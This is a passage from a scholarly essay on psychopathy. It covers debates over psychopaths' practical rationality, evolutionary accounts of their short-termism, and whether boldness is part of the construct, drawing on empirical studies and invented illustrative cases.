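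They reject two replies Maibom might make. The first is that failure itself proves irrationality, but a man who shoots at his friend's attacker and hits his friend has failed without being irrational. The second is that a means is available if ordinary players find it, but a blind person who chooses apples by taste is rational, even though sighted people would pick the ripe ones by colour. The experiments therefore leave the question open. To settle it, researchers would have to find out what the players had noticed. If a player said that the deck was bad and drew from it anyway, while still wanting to win, that would be good evidence for Maibom.

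This reply defends psychopaths' rationality more successfully than their competence, because someone who keeps failing to notice that he is losing will lose his money whether or not he counts as irrational.

### How general the deficits are

Jurjako and Malatesti (2017) address that worry, although their paper is mainly about the law. They respond to scholars who think psychopaths should be excused, wholly or partly, because they can't understand moral reasons or control themselves. They distinguish general capacities from specific ones. A driver who can't handle an icy road at high speed lacks a specific capacity, but we still say she can drive. Excusing psychopaths as a group would require evidence that they lack a general capacity, and Jurjako and Malatesti think the evidence shows at most that they lack some specific ones.

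The results on moral understanding have not held up well. In the 1990s James Blair found that psychopathic offenders did not distinguish moral rules, such as not hitting people, from conventions, such as not talking in class. When Aharoni and colleagues later had offenders sort violations into these two kinds, those high in psychopathy did as well as the others. A study of adolescent offenders also did not replicate Blair's finding.

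Results on gambling and learning tasks are also inconsistent. Several teams found no difference between psychopathic and other offenders on the Iowa gambling task or similar tasks. Pera-Guardiola and colleagues (2016) found that offenders high in psychopathy did about as well on the card-sorting test as people without it, and better than offenders with weaker psychopathic traits.

Attention seems to explain part of the inconsistency. When experimenters direct psychopathic prisoners' attention to the relevant part of a face, the prisoners recognise fear normally. In 2015 Baskin-Sommers and colleagues trained such prisoners to attend to information they would otherwise have missed, and the prisoners improved on both the practised tasks and new ones. People who lacked the underlying ability should not have improved so easily. Outside a laboratory, however, there is usually nobody to direct their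 attention.

Narrow attention could also be the common cause that the rationalists were looking for. A man intent on emptying a till may fail to notice the cashier's fear and, for the same reason, the camera whose footage will send him to prison. This one flaw would explain some of his cruelty and some of his bad planning without assuming that he is unable to respond to reasons. It would explain only part of his indifference, though. Jurjako and Malatesti point out that a frightened cashier also cries, puts up her hands and offers money, and a robber can hardly miss all of that.

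Their conclusion that psychopaths have no substantial impairment on unemotional tests of executive function is slightly too favourable. The later pooled analysis found deficits, so the impairment is better described as mild than absent. A deficit much too small to excuse a robbery can still end a person's career. Wonderly's *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* describes psychopaths as perfectly capable of basic means-end reasoning, which seems fair if the claim goes no further than that.

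### A cold planner and a warm, reckless man

Two invented people help to separate these views. Ingrid buys run-down blocks of flats. She has never felt sorry for a tenant or anyone else, but she keeps up the repairs because fines would cost her more. She has waited eleven years for one elderly owner to sell, saves a third of her income and has a medical check-up every spring. Owen will drive all night to help a friend, and he cries when he thinks about what he did to his mother's savings. But he has lost five jobs and his driving licence, and he seldom pays anyone back.

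On the PCL-R, Ingrid might score 14 on Factor 1 and 1 on Factor 2, while Owen might score 1 on Factor 1 and 15 on Factor 2. Their totals would be 15 and 16, both far below the threshold for a diagnosis. A study that recorded only totals would show almost no difference between them.

If a single incapacity caused both indifference to others and neglect of one's own future, Ingrid, who shows only the first, should not exist. A defender of that view might say that her patience comes from a strong present desire to own buildings, and so isn't a response to her future reasons. But that desire doesn't explain why she attends check-ups when she feels well, to prevent illnesses she doesn't have. The defender could attribute the check-ups to a present desire to live long, but most people's prudence could be explained the same way, so this would not distinguish it from hers.

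A better answer is that Ingrid understands her tenants' reasons but ignores them. The argument applies only to people who can't grasp moral reasons, so she isn't a counterexample. But this answer makes the argument irrelevant to whether an uncaring agent can be competent. If someone can understand other people's reasons, be unmoved by them and still plan for decades, then lack of concern for others doesn't destroy competence.

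Jurjako and Malatesti's view allows Ingrid to be both cold and patient, though she might occasionally miss a warning when she is too intent on a deal. But their evidence comes largely from offenders, most of whom run their lives much more like Owen than like Ingrid. It shows that these offenders' deficits are patchy, but not that people like Ingrid are common.

Clinicians have long described people like Owen. Psychiatrists used to distinguish "primary" psychopaths from "secondary" ones, whose trouble came from something else, such as anxiety. Lilienfeld and colleagues summarise the classic descriptions, in which secondary psychopaths commit as much crime as primary ones but are capable of guilt, empathy, deep love and loyalty. These descriptions are modest evidence because they were based on clinicians' impressions, not measurements.

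Owen's case makes the idea of a single incapacity harder to defend but doesn't refute it, since people can ruin their lives for many reasons. Other people's reasons move him, so his neglect of his own future must have some other cause, perhaps steep discounting or weak inhibition. A defender who accepts this has to show that recklessness in a callous man has a different cause from Owen's. The planning studies, in which callousness made little difference, suggest that the cause is usually the same.

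## Whether short-termism is an evolved strategy

Coldness and recklessness are different traits, but the factors that measure them, Factor 1 and Factor 2, correlate at about .5. Some evolutionary psychologists think natural selection linked the two traits. In their view, people who exploited others, took quick gains and moved on left enough descendants for the combination to survive. Psychopaths' short-termism would then be part of a strategy that once worked rather than a malfunction.

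### Fast and slow lives

Life-history theory is about how organisms divide limited time and energy between growing, staying alive and reproducing. In *A critique of life history approaches to human trait covariation*, Zietsch and Sidari (2019) describe the theory before criticising it. Small species tend to mature early, have many offspring, invest little in each and die young, which biologists call a fast life history. Large species tend to show the opposite pattern, a slow life history. Random danger may favour the fast pattern, because an animal that will probably be killed soon gains little by delaying reproduction to keep growing.

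In 1985 the psychologist J. Philippe Rushton suggested that people within one population might differ along the same line. Later psychologists extended the idea from growth and reproduction to personality, so that a "fast" person has sex early, changes partners often, takes risks and invests little in children. Steep delay discounting would fit this pattern well. In 2010 Peter Jonason and colleagues applied the idea to psychopathy and the other dark triad traits.

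### Why cheats might stay rare

The psychologist Linda Mealey had already proposed a more specific theory in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (1995). It starts from the idea that guilt, shame and love help people keep their promises. Cheating often brings short-term gains, but a known cheat soon runs out of partners. People who feel bad after cheating tend to stop, so they earn a good reputation and its long-term benefits. Once most people can trust each other, someone without these emotions can exploit that trust. Mealey thought that sociopaths, her word for psychopaths, were cheats of this kind and would prosper only while they were uncommon.

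Biologists call this frequency dependence, meaning that a strategy's success depends on how many others use it. Mealey illustrated her theory with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-person game in which a player does better by cheating whatever the partner does. That game alone can't keep cheats rare, because if people meet at random and never learn who cheated, cheats always do better and eventually take over. Andrew Colman, in a commentary listed by PhilArchive, objected that her two-person game was the wrong model. His title points to another game, Chicken, in which players do worst when both are aggressive.

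An invented example of that kind shows how the numbers can work. The payoffs stand for success in raising children.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator gets | 3 | 1 |
| A cheat gets | 4 | −8 |

Two cheats do badly because neither backs down and they end up in a damaging fight. If a share p of the population cheats and people meet at random, the averages are

cooperator = 3(1 − p) + p = 3 − 2p

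cheat = 4(1 − p) − 8p = 4 − 12p

When 2 per cent of people cheat, a cheat scores 3.76 on average and a cooperator 2.96, so cheats leave more children and their share of the population grows. When 30 per cent cheat, a cheat scores 0.4 and a cooperator 2.4, so the share of cheats shrinks. The two do equally well when 10 per cent cheat, and the share settles there.

Mealey estimated that 3 to 4 per cent of men and under 1 per cent of women are sociopaths. For cheats to make up 4 per cent of the population in this example, each would have to lose 23 instead of 8 when two of them meet. Nobody has measured such payoffs in the societies where humans evolved. The model therefore shows that a small, stable minority of cheats is possible, but not that psychopaths are such a minority.

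The 10 per cent could also mean that everyone cheats in a tenth of their dealings. Mealey allowed for some flexibility. Her primary sociopaths inherit a strong disposition to cheat whatever their surroundings, while her secondary sociopaths start cheating in response to a disadvantaged childhood. *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, a recent study, goes further and favours the view that people generally cooperate and only a minority of their actions are psychopathic.

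Reputation gives cheats a reason to move on. Suppose cooperation earns 3 per meeting and cheating earns 4, but after five meetings everyone in the village knows who cheats and refuses to deal with them. Over ten meetings in one village, a cooperator earns 30 and a cheat earns 20. A cheat who leaves after the fifth meeting, and loses one meeting to travel, earns 20 in the time it takes a cooperator to earn 18. If the cheat loses two meetings to travel, the cooperator earns 21 in the same time, which is more than the cheat.

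Selection could favour cheats who leave at the right moment even if they don't plan to, because a man who gets bored easily and dislikes obligations will leave anyway. This is the best argument for treating short-termism as part of the strategy, and it fits the patients in *The Mask of Sanity* who dropped whatever had started to go well. But a man who simply can't stick at anything would behave the same way, so evolutionary psychologists have looked for other evidence.

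### Number of children

If the strategy works, people high in psychopathy should have more children or start having them earlier. Međedović and Hromatko's *Adaptiveness of dark personalities* (2025) tested both predictions on 690 Croatians aged 21 to 66, chosen to resemble the national population. Each completed a 28-item questionnaire, with seven items each for psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism (enjoyment of other people's suffering).

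The simple correlations of psychopathy with number of children and with age at first birth were both −.01, or almost zero. A relation appeared only when the researchers held constant the other three traits, along with sex, age, education, income and town size. The coefficient for number of children was then 0.17, with a standard error of 0.08. In this type of model, a person one point higher on the five-point psychopathy scale has e^0.17, or 1.19, times as many children as an otherwise similar person. At the sample's average of 1.36 children, that is about a quarter of a child more. The margin of error runs from roughly 1 to 39 per cent more children.

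Adjusting for age is sensible, since younger people have had less time to have children. Adjusting for sadism is more doubtful. Sadism correlated at .55 with psychopathy and was associated with having fewer children, so adjusting for it means comparing people high in psychopathy with others who enjoy cruelty equally. Psychopathy may predict more children in that comparison, but selection acts on people with all their traits, and people high in psychopathy in this sample had an ordinary number of children.

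People higher in psychopathy also had their first child earlier in the adjusted model, which Međedović and Hromatko describe as the first direct evidence of such a link. The link weakened to p = .07 in a second analysis, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The advantage was no greater for men than for women, although many versions of the theory predict a greater one for men. Many participants could still have more children, and the researchers consider their evidence on psychopathy less conclusive than their evidence on sadism.

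Earlier results also conflict, and *Is it good to be bad?* (Ene, Wong and Salali, 2022) reviews studies that found more children among people high in psychopathy and others that found fewer. It also reports that parents who score high invest less in their children and treat them more harshly. The fast-strategy hypothesis predicts this, but counting children can then overstate reproductive success, because neglected children may do less well and have fewer children themselves.

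*Nepotistic Patterns of Violent Psychopathy* (Krupp, Sewall and colleagues, 2012) cites studies linking psychopathy to early sexual activity and to greater effort in finding mates. But number of sexual partners is a weaker test of an evolved strategy than it looks. Promiscuity and short marriages are items on the PCL-R, so a high scorer is by definition more likely to have had many partners.

### Harm to relatives

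Krupp and colleagues devised a less circular test. Relatives share many genes, so an evolved strategy should generally not involve harming them. Mental illness, by contrast, raises the risk of violence against relatives. If psychopathy were a disorder of that kind, highly psychopathic violent men should attack their own families more than other violent men do.

The team used the files of 289 violent offenders assessed at a mental health centre in Ontario. Raters completed the PCL-R from the files, and 109 of the men scored 25 or higher. The researchers also recorded the victim of the offence that had brought each man there. Thirty-two victims were parents, children or full siblings, nine were more distant relatives, and 248 were not blood relatives, including wives and stepchildren.

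Men with higher psychopathy scores had victims who were less closely related to them, the reverse of what the disorder view predicts. The association was modest (a fit of 0.06, where 1 is perfect). It held when the researchers excluded sexual assaults, which men might avoid committing against relatives for other reasons. Men high in psychopathy were also less likely to have been living with relatives. Excluding the 49 men who had been living with relatives reduced the fit to 0.02 and left the result just short of significance (p = .065), so part of the effect comes from opportunity.

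The comparison also has a weakness that removing cases can't fix. It includes only men who had committed a serious offence, and counts only one offence for each. A man who attacks many strangers and sometimes his brother will probably be recorded for attacking a stranger, while a man whose only violent act was against his brother will be recorded for that. The first man would then seem to spare his family, even though he attacked his brother more often than the second man did.

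Leedom and Hartoonian Almas (2012), in *Is psychopathy a disorder or an adaptation?*, disputed both the link between psychopathy and sparing relatives and the conclusion that psychopathy is a strategy. Krupp and colleagues replied in *Psychopathy, adaptation, and disorder* that even rare violence matters because it so badly damages the victim's chances of having descendants. They conceded that a psychopath's relatives may suffer substantial harm over a lifetime, including to their reputations. The offence records don't cover borrowing money from parents or failing to support children. The finding about relatives therefore counts against the idea that psychopathy makes men indiscriminately violent, but it gives little reason to think these men's families do well.

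### Handedness and early development

Disturbances before or around birth, such as infection or lack of oxygen, raise the risk of several mental disorders. They may also make a child slightly more likely to be left-handed or to use both hands. Pullman, Refaie and colleagues reasoned in *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?* (2021) that if psychopathy is a disorder of this sort, people who have it should be less likely than others to be right-handed. They combined 16 studies and found no reliable difference in handedness between people with high and low psychopathy scores in the general population, among offenders or among psychiatric patients.

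Handedness seems to be a sound marker. *Non-right-handedness is more common across multiple mental health conditions* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a review of earlier meta-analyses that found more left- and mixed-handedness among people with mental or neurodevelopmental disorders. But the marker is weak, since about one person in ten is left-handed and most of them are healthy. The 16 studies covered just over 1,800 people in total, according to Big Think's *How psychopathy might be an evolutionary adaptation*. Even if these people split evenly into high and low scorers and came from one population, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 3 percentage points in left-handedness between the two groups, so the studies could easily miss a real rise from 10 to 12 per cent. PsyPost's *Meta-analysis suggests psychopathy may be an adaptation rather than a mental disorder* (2022) notes that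 the samples included women, to whom the adaptive theory may not apply.

Other markers are consistent with the null result. Pullman and colleagues cite work by Martin Lalumière and colleagues, who found that offenders with higher psychopathy scores had fewer birth complications and more symmetrical bodies than other offenders. Small random asymmetries are another sign of disturbed development. The evidence against this kind of disorder is therefore reasonable, though a condition can have other causes that don't affect handedness or symmetry.

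### Disorder, mutation or strategy

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a disorder. Both Krupp and colleagues and Pullman and colleagues use Jerome Wakefield's definition, in which a mental disorder is a harmful failure of some mechanism to perform the function it evolved to perform. Psychopathy is plainly harmful, but if natural selection favored it, no mechanism has failed and it isn't a disorder in this sense. Pullman and colleagues accept that extreme forms are almost certainly dysfunctional, much as a bone can be too dense, and ask only whether psychopathy is adaptive on average.

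The mutation account explains how psychopathy could persist without any reproductive benefit. Each generation acquires new, slightly harmful genetic variants, and selection removes them slowly. If thousands of genes affect empathy and self-control, some people will always inherit an unusually large number of these variants. Many ailments persist for the same reason.

If frequency-dependent selection maintains psychopathy, the genetic variants behind it should be fairly common, whereas if new mutations maintain it, rare variants should play a large role. Zietsch and Sidari report that rare variants have an outsized influence on the complex human traits that geneticists have examined. This favours mutation as a general explanation, but geneticists would need to examine psychopathy in the same way to be sure that it fits the pattern.

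Glenn, Kurzban and Raine (2011), in *Evolutionary Theory and Psychopathy*, compared the theories and found the evidence too weak to choose between them. In *The sociopathy of sociobiology* (1995), the behavioural geneticist Wim Crusio called Mealey's evolutionary reasoning logically flawed, and in 2004 he argued that at least one other hypothesis explains her data equally well. Later tests have not removed that problem. They found an ordinary number of children and an ordinary proportion of left-handers among psychopaths, which is consistent with the adaptive view, but the results would be much the same if psychopathy were a harmless accident of inheritance.

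### Whether people can be fast or slow

The idea of fast and slow people has drawn separate criticism, mostly about genetics. Zietsch and Sidari point out that species differ because selection has worked on them separately for a very long time, whereas two brothers differ mainly because they inherited different halves of their parents' genes. Selection can combine large bodies with devoted parenting in a species, but not in a group of people who keep having children with everyone else, because reproduction breaks the combination up.

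If one gene variant made people callous and another, on a different chromosome, made them impatient, a man with one copy of each would pass both to only a quarter of his children. Half would get just one, and a quarter would get neither. Real traits depend on thousands of variants, which makes combinations of traits even harder to keep together. In Zietsch and Sidari's simulations, even strong selection for a combination produced only a weak correlation between the traits, and the correlation disappeared as soon as selection stopped.

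Twin studies count against the possible defence that people's genes need not differ because everyone inherits the ability to develop a fast or slow strategy, depending on their childhood. One study estimated that 65 per cent of the variation in a fast–slow score was genetic and that none came from the twins' shared home environment, which would include poverty and harsh parenting. For psychopathy, Pullman and colleagues see little evidence for Mealey's secondary type. Bad homes predict antisocial behaviour in most children, but callous children misbehave at similar rates whatever their home is like.

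Stearns and Rodrigues (2020), in *On the use of "life history theory" in evolutionary psychology*, object to how psychologists describe environments as "harsh". Harshness could mean more deaths, slower growth, lower fertility or greater unpredictability in any of these, and each leads to different predictions. Early maturity may also result from good food rather than danger. They add that biologists first saw the fast–slow pattern when comparing large groups of species, where it leaves much of the variation unexplained. They consider its relevance to differences among individuals unclear.

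Tests in animals have given the idea little support. Zietsch and Sidari cite a meta-analysis of traits that should go together in fast or slow individuals of the same species, which found an average correlation of .06, and .02 in vertebrates. Psychologists can also make the theory fit almost any human result. Worry and caution should be slow traits under the theory, but when anxious people scored as fast on other measures, some researchers reclassified anxiety as fast and counted the result as support.

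Defenders have held to their position. Woodley of Menie, Luoto and colleagues reanalysed data on other species and on human heredity and say the results challenge Zietsch and Sidari's main claims. Del Giudice (2020) replied point by point but grants that critics have found gaps in the theory of how childhood shapes these strategies. Chang and Lu (2025), in *Life History and Child Development*, still argue that principles drawn from comparing species can explain differences between people, because people adjust to their circumstances as they develop.

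Mealey's theory doesn't depend on the fast–slow scale, since cheats can prosper while they are rare whether or not humans in general vary from fast to slow. The argument about inheritance is more of a problem, because her primary sociopaths need charm, coldness and restlessness to occur together. A single cause could produce several of these traits, and Mealey, like Byrnes, pointed to a weakly aroused nervous system. But then the traits would occur together because of how the body works, and selection need never have favoured the combination.

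### Which half looks like a strategy

Factor 2, with its impulsivity, irresponsibility and early behavior problems, matches the theory's description of a fast life. Factor 1 does not require haste, since a charming, remorseless person can exploit people slowly.

Signs of reproductive success, however, are mostly associated with Factor 1. Ene, Wong and Salali cite studies in which only the interpersonal traits predicted having more children. In the handedness analysis, right-handedness tended to be more common among offenders with stronger interpersonal and affective traits and less common among those with stronger behavioural traits. Both patterns come from small sets of studies and may not hold up. If they do, the charm and coldness would look more like an evolved strategy, and the short-termism more like a dysfunction.

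### If selection did join them

If the adaptive account is right, impatience and exploitation go together because of conditions in the human past, when groups were small, gossip travelled quickly and a cheat had to take what he could and leave. A world with large prizes and partners who forget slowly would instead reward exploitation combined with patience. If someone in the village example cooperated 19 times at 3 each and then betrayed a partner once for a prize of 50, he would earn 107 over 20 meetings, while the cheat who keeps moving would earn about 67.

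Ingrid, the landlord who waited eleven years for a building, is an exploiter of roughly this kind. Selection may have made people like her uncommon, because few of our ancestors had anything worth waiting eleven years for, but it could not make them impossible. They are also possible under the mutation account, since a person can inherit many mutations that impair empathy and few that impair self-control.

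## Whether boldness belongs to psychopathy

The capable psychopath of popular imagination is calm under pressure, persuasive and hard to frighten. Psychologists call these qualities boldness, and they disagree about whether boldness is part of psychopathy. The answer affects how competent psychopaths look on average, since bold people scored slightly above average on intelligence tests and callous people slightly below. If boldness is included, psychopathy has an adaptive part, and the composed, capable psychopath is a typical case. Otherwise, his composure is a trait separate from his psychopathy.

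Lilienfeld (2016) describes two views of psychopathy. Some authors hold that it is by definition a personality disorder, or by definition leads to crime and irresponsibility, so it makes no sense to list advantages among its features. Others see it as a hybrid that combines outward charm, poise and resilience with serious underlying emotional deficits.

Whether composed, uncaring people exist doesn't depend on how psychopathy is defined. But if boldness and lack of concern are separate traits, studies showing that bold people do well provide little evidence about people who don't care about others.

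### From Cleckley's mask to a boldness scale

The mask in Cleckley's *The Mask of Sanity* is the appearance of good adjustment. He wrote that the typical psychopath "tends to embody the concept of a well-adjusted, happy person" and that a psychiatric examination finds nothing wrong with him. Lilienfeld and colleagues call this figure a chimera, a creature made of parts that don't belong together, because his appealing first impression hides emotional emptiness. When Crego and Widiger asked members of the public to rate Cleckley's 15 cases on his own criteria, superficial charm ranked fifth out of 18 traits, at 4.15 on a scale of 1 to 5. Low anxiety and assertiveness also got high ratings. The ratings confirm that Cleckley described bold people, but he chose which patients to describe, so they may not be representative of psychopaths in general.

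Other clinicians noticed the same thing. The German psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin described a charismatic type he called the morbid liar and swindler. Even the McCords, who considered lovelessness central to the condition, thought psychopaths had little anxiety or inner conflict. David Lykken, who ran the maze experiment with electric shocks, thought fearlessness caused psychopathy. In his view, most parents rely on punishment to teach right and wrong, and a child who barely fears punishment learns little from it.

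Researchers came to measure boldness with the Psychopathic Personality Inventory. In 2003 Stephen Benning and colleagues found that seven of its eight scales fell into two groups, fearless dominance, which serves as the boldness score, and self-centred impulsivity. The eighth scale, coldheartedness, fitted neither group, and researchers often leave it out, although it is the scale closest to a lack of concern for others.

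The triarchic model of 2009 then made boldness one of its three traits. According to cplabwiki's *Triarchic Psychopathy Measure*, the 19 items of the boldness scale come from an inventory written to extend and refine fearless dominance. Boldness and fearless dominance scores correlate at .74, so they measure much the same thing.

### The critics' evidence

Miller and Lynam (2011), in *An Examination of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory's Nomological Network*, combined 61 samples from 49 publications. A nomological network is the set of links with other traits and behaviour that a measure should show if it measures what it is meant to. A measure of psychopathy, for instance, should correlate with aggression and low empathy. The table gives some of the average correlations they found.

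| Other measure | Fearless dominance | Self-centred impulsivity |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood) | −.50 | .30 |
| Extraversion | .50 | −.11 |
| Agreeableness | −.10 | −.49 |
| Conscientiousness | .00 | −.51 |
| Sensation seeking | .47 | .44 |
| Empathy | −.09 | −.23 |
| Antisocial behaviour | .12 | .36 |
| Aggression | −.04 | .42 |
| Other psychopathy scales, Factor 1 type | .23 | .38 |
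| Other psychopathy scales, Factor 2 type | .07 | .56 |
| Other psychopathy scales, total | .16 | .51 |

Self-centred impulsivity works as a measure of psychopathy should, but fearless dominance mostly picks out people who are calm and outgoing. Fearless dominance predicts even the cold, manipulative traits of Factor 1, which it was supposed to capture, less well than self-centred impulsivity does. Miller and Lynam suggest calling it stable extraversion and point out that its correlates resemble those of happiness and self-esteem more than those of psychopathy.

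The correlation between boldness and empathy matters most for the question of capable, uncaring agents. It is −.09, so boldness accounts for less than 1 per cent of the differences between people in empathy, and a bold person is about as likely as anyone else to care what happens to others.

Across 37 samples, the inventory's two halves, boldness and selfish impulsivity, have an average correlation of only .05. If both traits follow bell curves, about 18 per cent of the most selfish and impulsive sixth of the population would also be in the boldest sixth, compared with about 16 per cent if the traits were unrelated. Most selfish, impulsive people therefore don't have unusual boldness to mask those traits.

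Most of these figures come from questionnaires in which people describe themselves, and people who think well of themselves may claim to be both fearless and happy. *Psychopathy and Internalizing Psychopathology* offers a partial check. In one sample, 470 people described themselves, and in a second, 301 people described someone they knew. In both, boldness was mostly linked to fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety. So the link doesn't depend on self-flattery, but each informant rated both traits and symptoms, and a good impression of the person could have influenced both ratings.

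Miller and Lynam also mention a study in which psychologists and lawyers described successful psychopaths. The people described differed from criminal psychopaths mainly in being more conscientious, and they were much more antagonistic than people who score high on boldness. This suggests that self-discipline distinguishes successful psychopaths from criminal ones, although the descriptions depend on whom the psychologists and lawyers had in mind.

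### The defenders' reply

Lilienfeld, Patrick, Benning and colleagues (2012) replied in *The Role of Fearless Dominance in Psychopathy* that the critics' reasoning is close to circular. Anyone who assumes that psychopathy is purely harmful will deny that any beneficial trait belongs to it, whatever the data show.

They compare it with hypomania, a state of unusually high mood and energy. One hypomania questionnaire has a component about success and triumph over fear. People who score high on it report more well-being (r = .29) and less depression (r = −.15), yet nobody concludes that it doesn't belong in the questionnaire. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because that component also correlates with hypomanic symptoms (r = .26), whereas critics say boldness lacks such a link with the rest of psychopathy.

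Whether boldness has that link depends heavily on which scale stands for "the rest". Patrick and colleagues report these correlations with fearless dominance:

- PCL-R Factor 1: between .20 and .45 across studies, with most values near the lower end
- PCL-R Factor 2: lower still
- the second version of the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale: .53 with its Factor 1 and .40 with its Factor 2, in five studies of 1,274 people
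- a profile of the typical psychopath drawn up by experts: .47 and .50 in two studies
- Miller and Lynam's own newer questionnaire, the Elemental Psychopathy Assessment: .46, .50 and .57 in three studies

The two camps largely agree on the numbers for the PCL-R. Miller and Lynam say that fearless dominance and Factor 1 share less than 4 per cent of their variance, a correlation just under .2. Someone two standard deviations above average in boldness would therefore be expected to score only 0.4 of a standard deviation above average on Factor 1. Patrick and colleagues think the link runs mainly through two items, superficial charm and a grandiose sense of self-worth. Both belong to the interpersonal facet rather than the affective one, so boldness is reflected in the PCL-R as a way of dealing with people and has little to do with concern for them.

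Researchers who defend including boldness in psychopathy later pooled 32 samples, with 10,693 people, and left out every measure based on Hare's checklist. Boldness correlated at .39 with the remaining psychopathy scales, and at .44 with the best-validated ones. They found no good evidence that boldness was less closely related to psychopathy than meanness or disinhibition. Their reason for leaving out the checklist is plausible, since Hare developed it among prisoners and it may neglect advantages that help people stay out of prison.

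But these correlations can't settle what psychopathy is, because a scale correlates with boldness when its designers wrote items about boldness. The Self-Report Psychopathy Scale correlates at .31 with the triarchic boldness scale, and the Levenson scale at −.01. Skeem and Cooke made the same complaint about crime items in the PCL-R. The complaint applies to low correlations as well as high ones, so the PCL-R's low correlations with boldness show only that Hare left most of boldness out.

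The experts' profile is somewhat better evidence, because it reflects how specialists picture a psychopath rather than the wording of one questionnaire. But specialists have read Cleckley, so their picture may come partly from him.

### Bold psychopaths in prison, and bold people's fear

Two studies avoid part of this problem by sorting offenders into groups. Hicks and colleagues divided prisoners who met the PCL-R standard for psychopathy into the two familiar types, emotionally stable and aggressive. The stable group scored higher on boldness than the aggressive group (d = 0.88) and higher than prisoners who were not psychopaths (d = 0.73). These gaps are large, but some of the difference was inevitable because the researchers estimated boldness from the same personality questionnaire they had used to form the groups.

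Poythress and colleagues similarly grouped offenders with antisocial personality disorder. Their calm psychopathic group also scored higher than their anxious psychopathic group on social potency, the part of boldness that covers influence over others (d = 0.55). This difference is less open to the objection, since the grouping relied on anxiety and avoidance of harm, among other traits. So some people who meet the usual definition of psychopathy do seem to be composed, while others are very different.

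Defenders of including boldness in psychopathy also cite the startle response. People blink harder at a sudden noise while looking at something threatening, and this increase tends to be smaller in bold people. Miller and Lynam combined three studies and found an average effect of −.05, with an interval that included zero. Patrick and colleagues added three more studies and found −.17, with an interval from −.24 to −.09. The effect is probably real but small. It supports the idea that boldness involves low fear as well as cheerfulness, but it doesn't show that low fear makes people psychopathic.

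The defenders' case is weaker on conduct. In one study of offenders, boldness correlated at .26 with self-reported aggression used deliberately to get something, and at a non-significant .13 with hot-tempered aggression. *Psychopathic boldness* also reports moderate to large links with grandiose narcissism, an assertive and inflated self-regard, which is some reason not to treat boldness as simply healthy. But in Miller and Lynam's data, boldness correlated at .52 with a popular narcissism questionnaire that critics say measures a fairly healthy version of the trait. Its correlation with narcissistic personality disorder was almost exactly zero, though that figure came from only two samples.

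Patrick and colleagues agree with their critics that someone who scores high on fearless dominance alone is not especially callous, manipulative or impulsive, which is the point that matters most for the idea of an agent without concern for others. Patrick's group thinks other scales measure those traits.

### Whether boldness matters only in combination

The defenders mainly argue that nobody should expect boldness to do harm on its own. They say it produces the full picture of psychopathy when it occurs with disinhibition, meanness or both. They add that a psychopath without boldness would be a hopeless con artist, because his unpleasantness would put people off.

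The claim that boldness belongs to psychopathy could be a proposal to use "psychopath" for someone who has the whole combination of traits. No experiment could refute such a proposal, and we would learn nothing from it about how the traits affect one another.

The simplest testable version of the claim is that boldness improves prediction when added to the other traits. Miller and Lynam compared the inventory's total score, which includes boldness, with self-centred impulsivity alone. For almost every outcome, the total was no better a predictor, and it was often a worse one. For aggression, antisocial behaviour and drug use taken together, the correlation was .31 for the total and .45 for self-centred impulsivity. The two figures come from sets of studies that only partly overlap, but adding an irrelevant score to a relevant one would lower the correlation in much the same way.

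A more interesting version predicts an interaction, in which boldness makes a selfish person more harmful and leaves others alone or even improves them. Suppose that

harm = 0.4S + 0.1(B × S)

where B is boldness and S is self-centred impulsivity, both in standard deviations from the average. For someone with S = 2, each extra standard deviation of boldness adds 0.2 to harm. For someone with S = −2 it takes 0.2 away, and for an average person it does nothing. If the two traits are unrelated, boldness and harm will not correlate at all across the whole population, although boldness makes the worst people worse. Miller and Lynam's near-zero correlations with aggression are therefore compatible with this proposal, and researchers have to test the B × S term directly.

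Miller and Lynam said they could find no article that had tested for the predicted interaction. Patrick and colleagues knew of four, several of them by members of their own team, but none had found it to be significant.

The interaction failed its early tests, but those tests weren't very good, so it remains a reasonable guess. If the traits are unrelated and all three scores have a standard deviation of 1, a study would need about 650 people to detect the effect in the equation four times out of five. According to Miller and Lynam's list, one of the four publications included a large enough community sample, of 1,049, but another used 326 students and a third used 293 students and prisoners. The outcomes were also a poor match for the theory. They were demographic facts, diagnoses, personality scores and bodily reactions, whereas a mask should affect how many people someone deceives and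 how long he gets away with it.

### Work since 2019

Sleep, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *An examination of the Triarchic Model of psychopathy's nomological network*, repeated the analysis for the triarchic model and found much the same results. Meanness and disinhibition were strongly linked to other psychopathy measures and to antisocial conduct. Boldness was mainly associated with good adjustment and had only small links to antisocial conduct.

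They also found that meanness and disinhibition are hard to tell apart, because the two scales relate to other measures in similar ways. This makes it harder to separate indifference to others from neglect of one's own future. The planning studies offer some evidence that the two differ, since people high in disinhibition did clearly worse on the tasks and people high in meanness did hardly any worse.

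Others have asked whether the triarchic questionnaire measures three things. Researchers check this by seeing which items people tend to answer alike. Collison, Lynam and Miller (2019), in *Examining the Factor Structure and Validity of the Triarchic Model of Psychopathy*, report that three-part solutions all fit badly. Van Til, Sharpe and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the Validity and Factor Structure of the Triarchic Model of Psychopathy*, found that a six-part solution fit best. Both are conference posters co-written by Miller and Lynam, who also co-wrote the meta-analysis by Sleep and colleagues, so a reanalysis by people outside the dispute would carry more weight.

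The defenders have revised their account of boldness too. Patrick, Kramer and colleagues (2019), in *Formulation of a Measurement Model for the Boldness Construct of Psychopathy*, built a new inventory with one general factor common to all its scales and two narrower factors behind some of them. *Evaluating the Structure of Psychopathic Personality Traits* notes that the older grouping into fearless dominance and self-centred impulsivity emerges in some studies and not in others. Patrick and colleagues mention signs that this grouping holds up better among students and the general public than among offenders.

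Researchers have continued to use the three traits despite the poor fit. Veltman, Poulton and colleagues (2023), in *Construct Validity of Triarchic Model Traits*, examined them at ages 18 and 26 in a long-running New Zealand study. *Associations between triarchic traits and mental health symptoms* (2025) uses them because they reconcile older descriptions of psychopathy. The model can be useful for that purpose even if its questionnaire needs rewriting.

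### A fearless rescuer and an anxious swindler

Marit is a mountain rescuer. She hangs from a helicopter in high wind without much change in her pulse, talks a terrified climber through the lift, and visits him in hospital the following week. She is patient, keeps her promises and checks her ropes twice.

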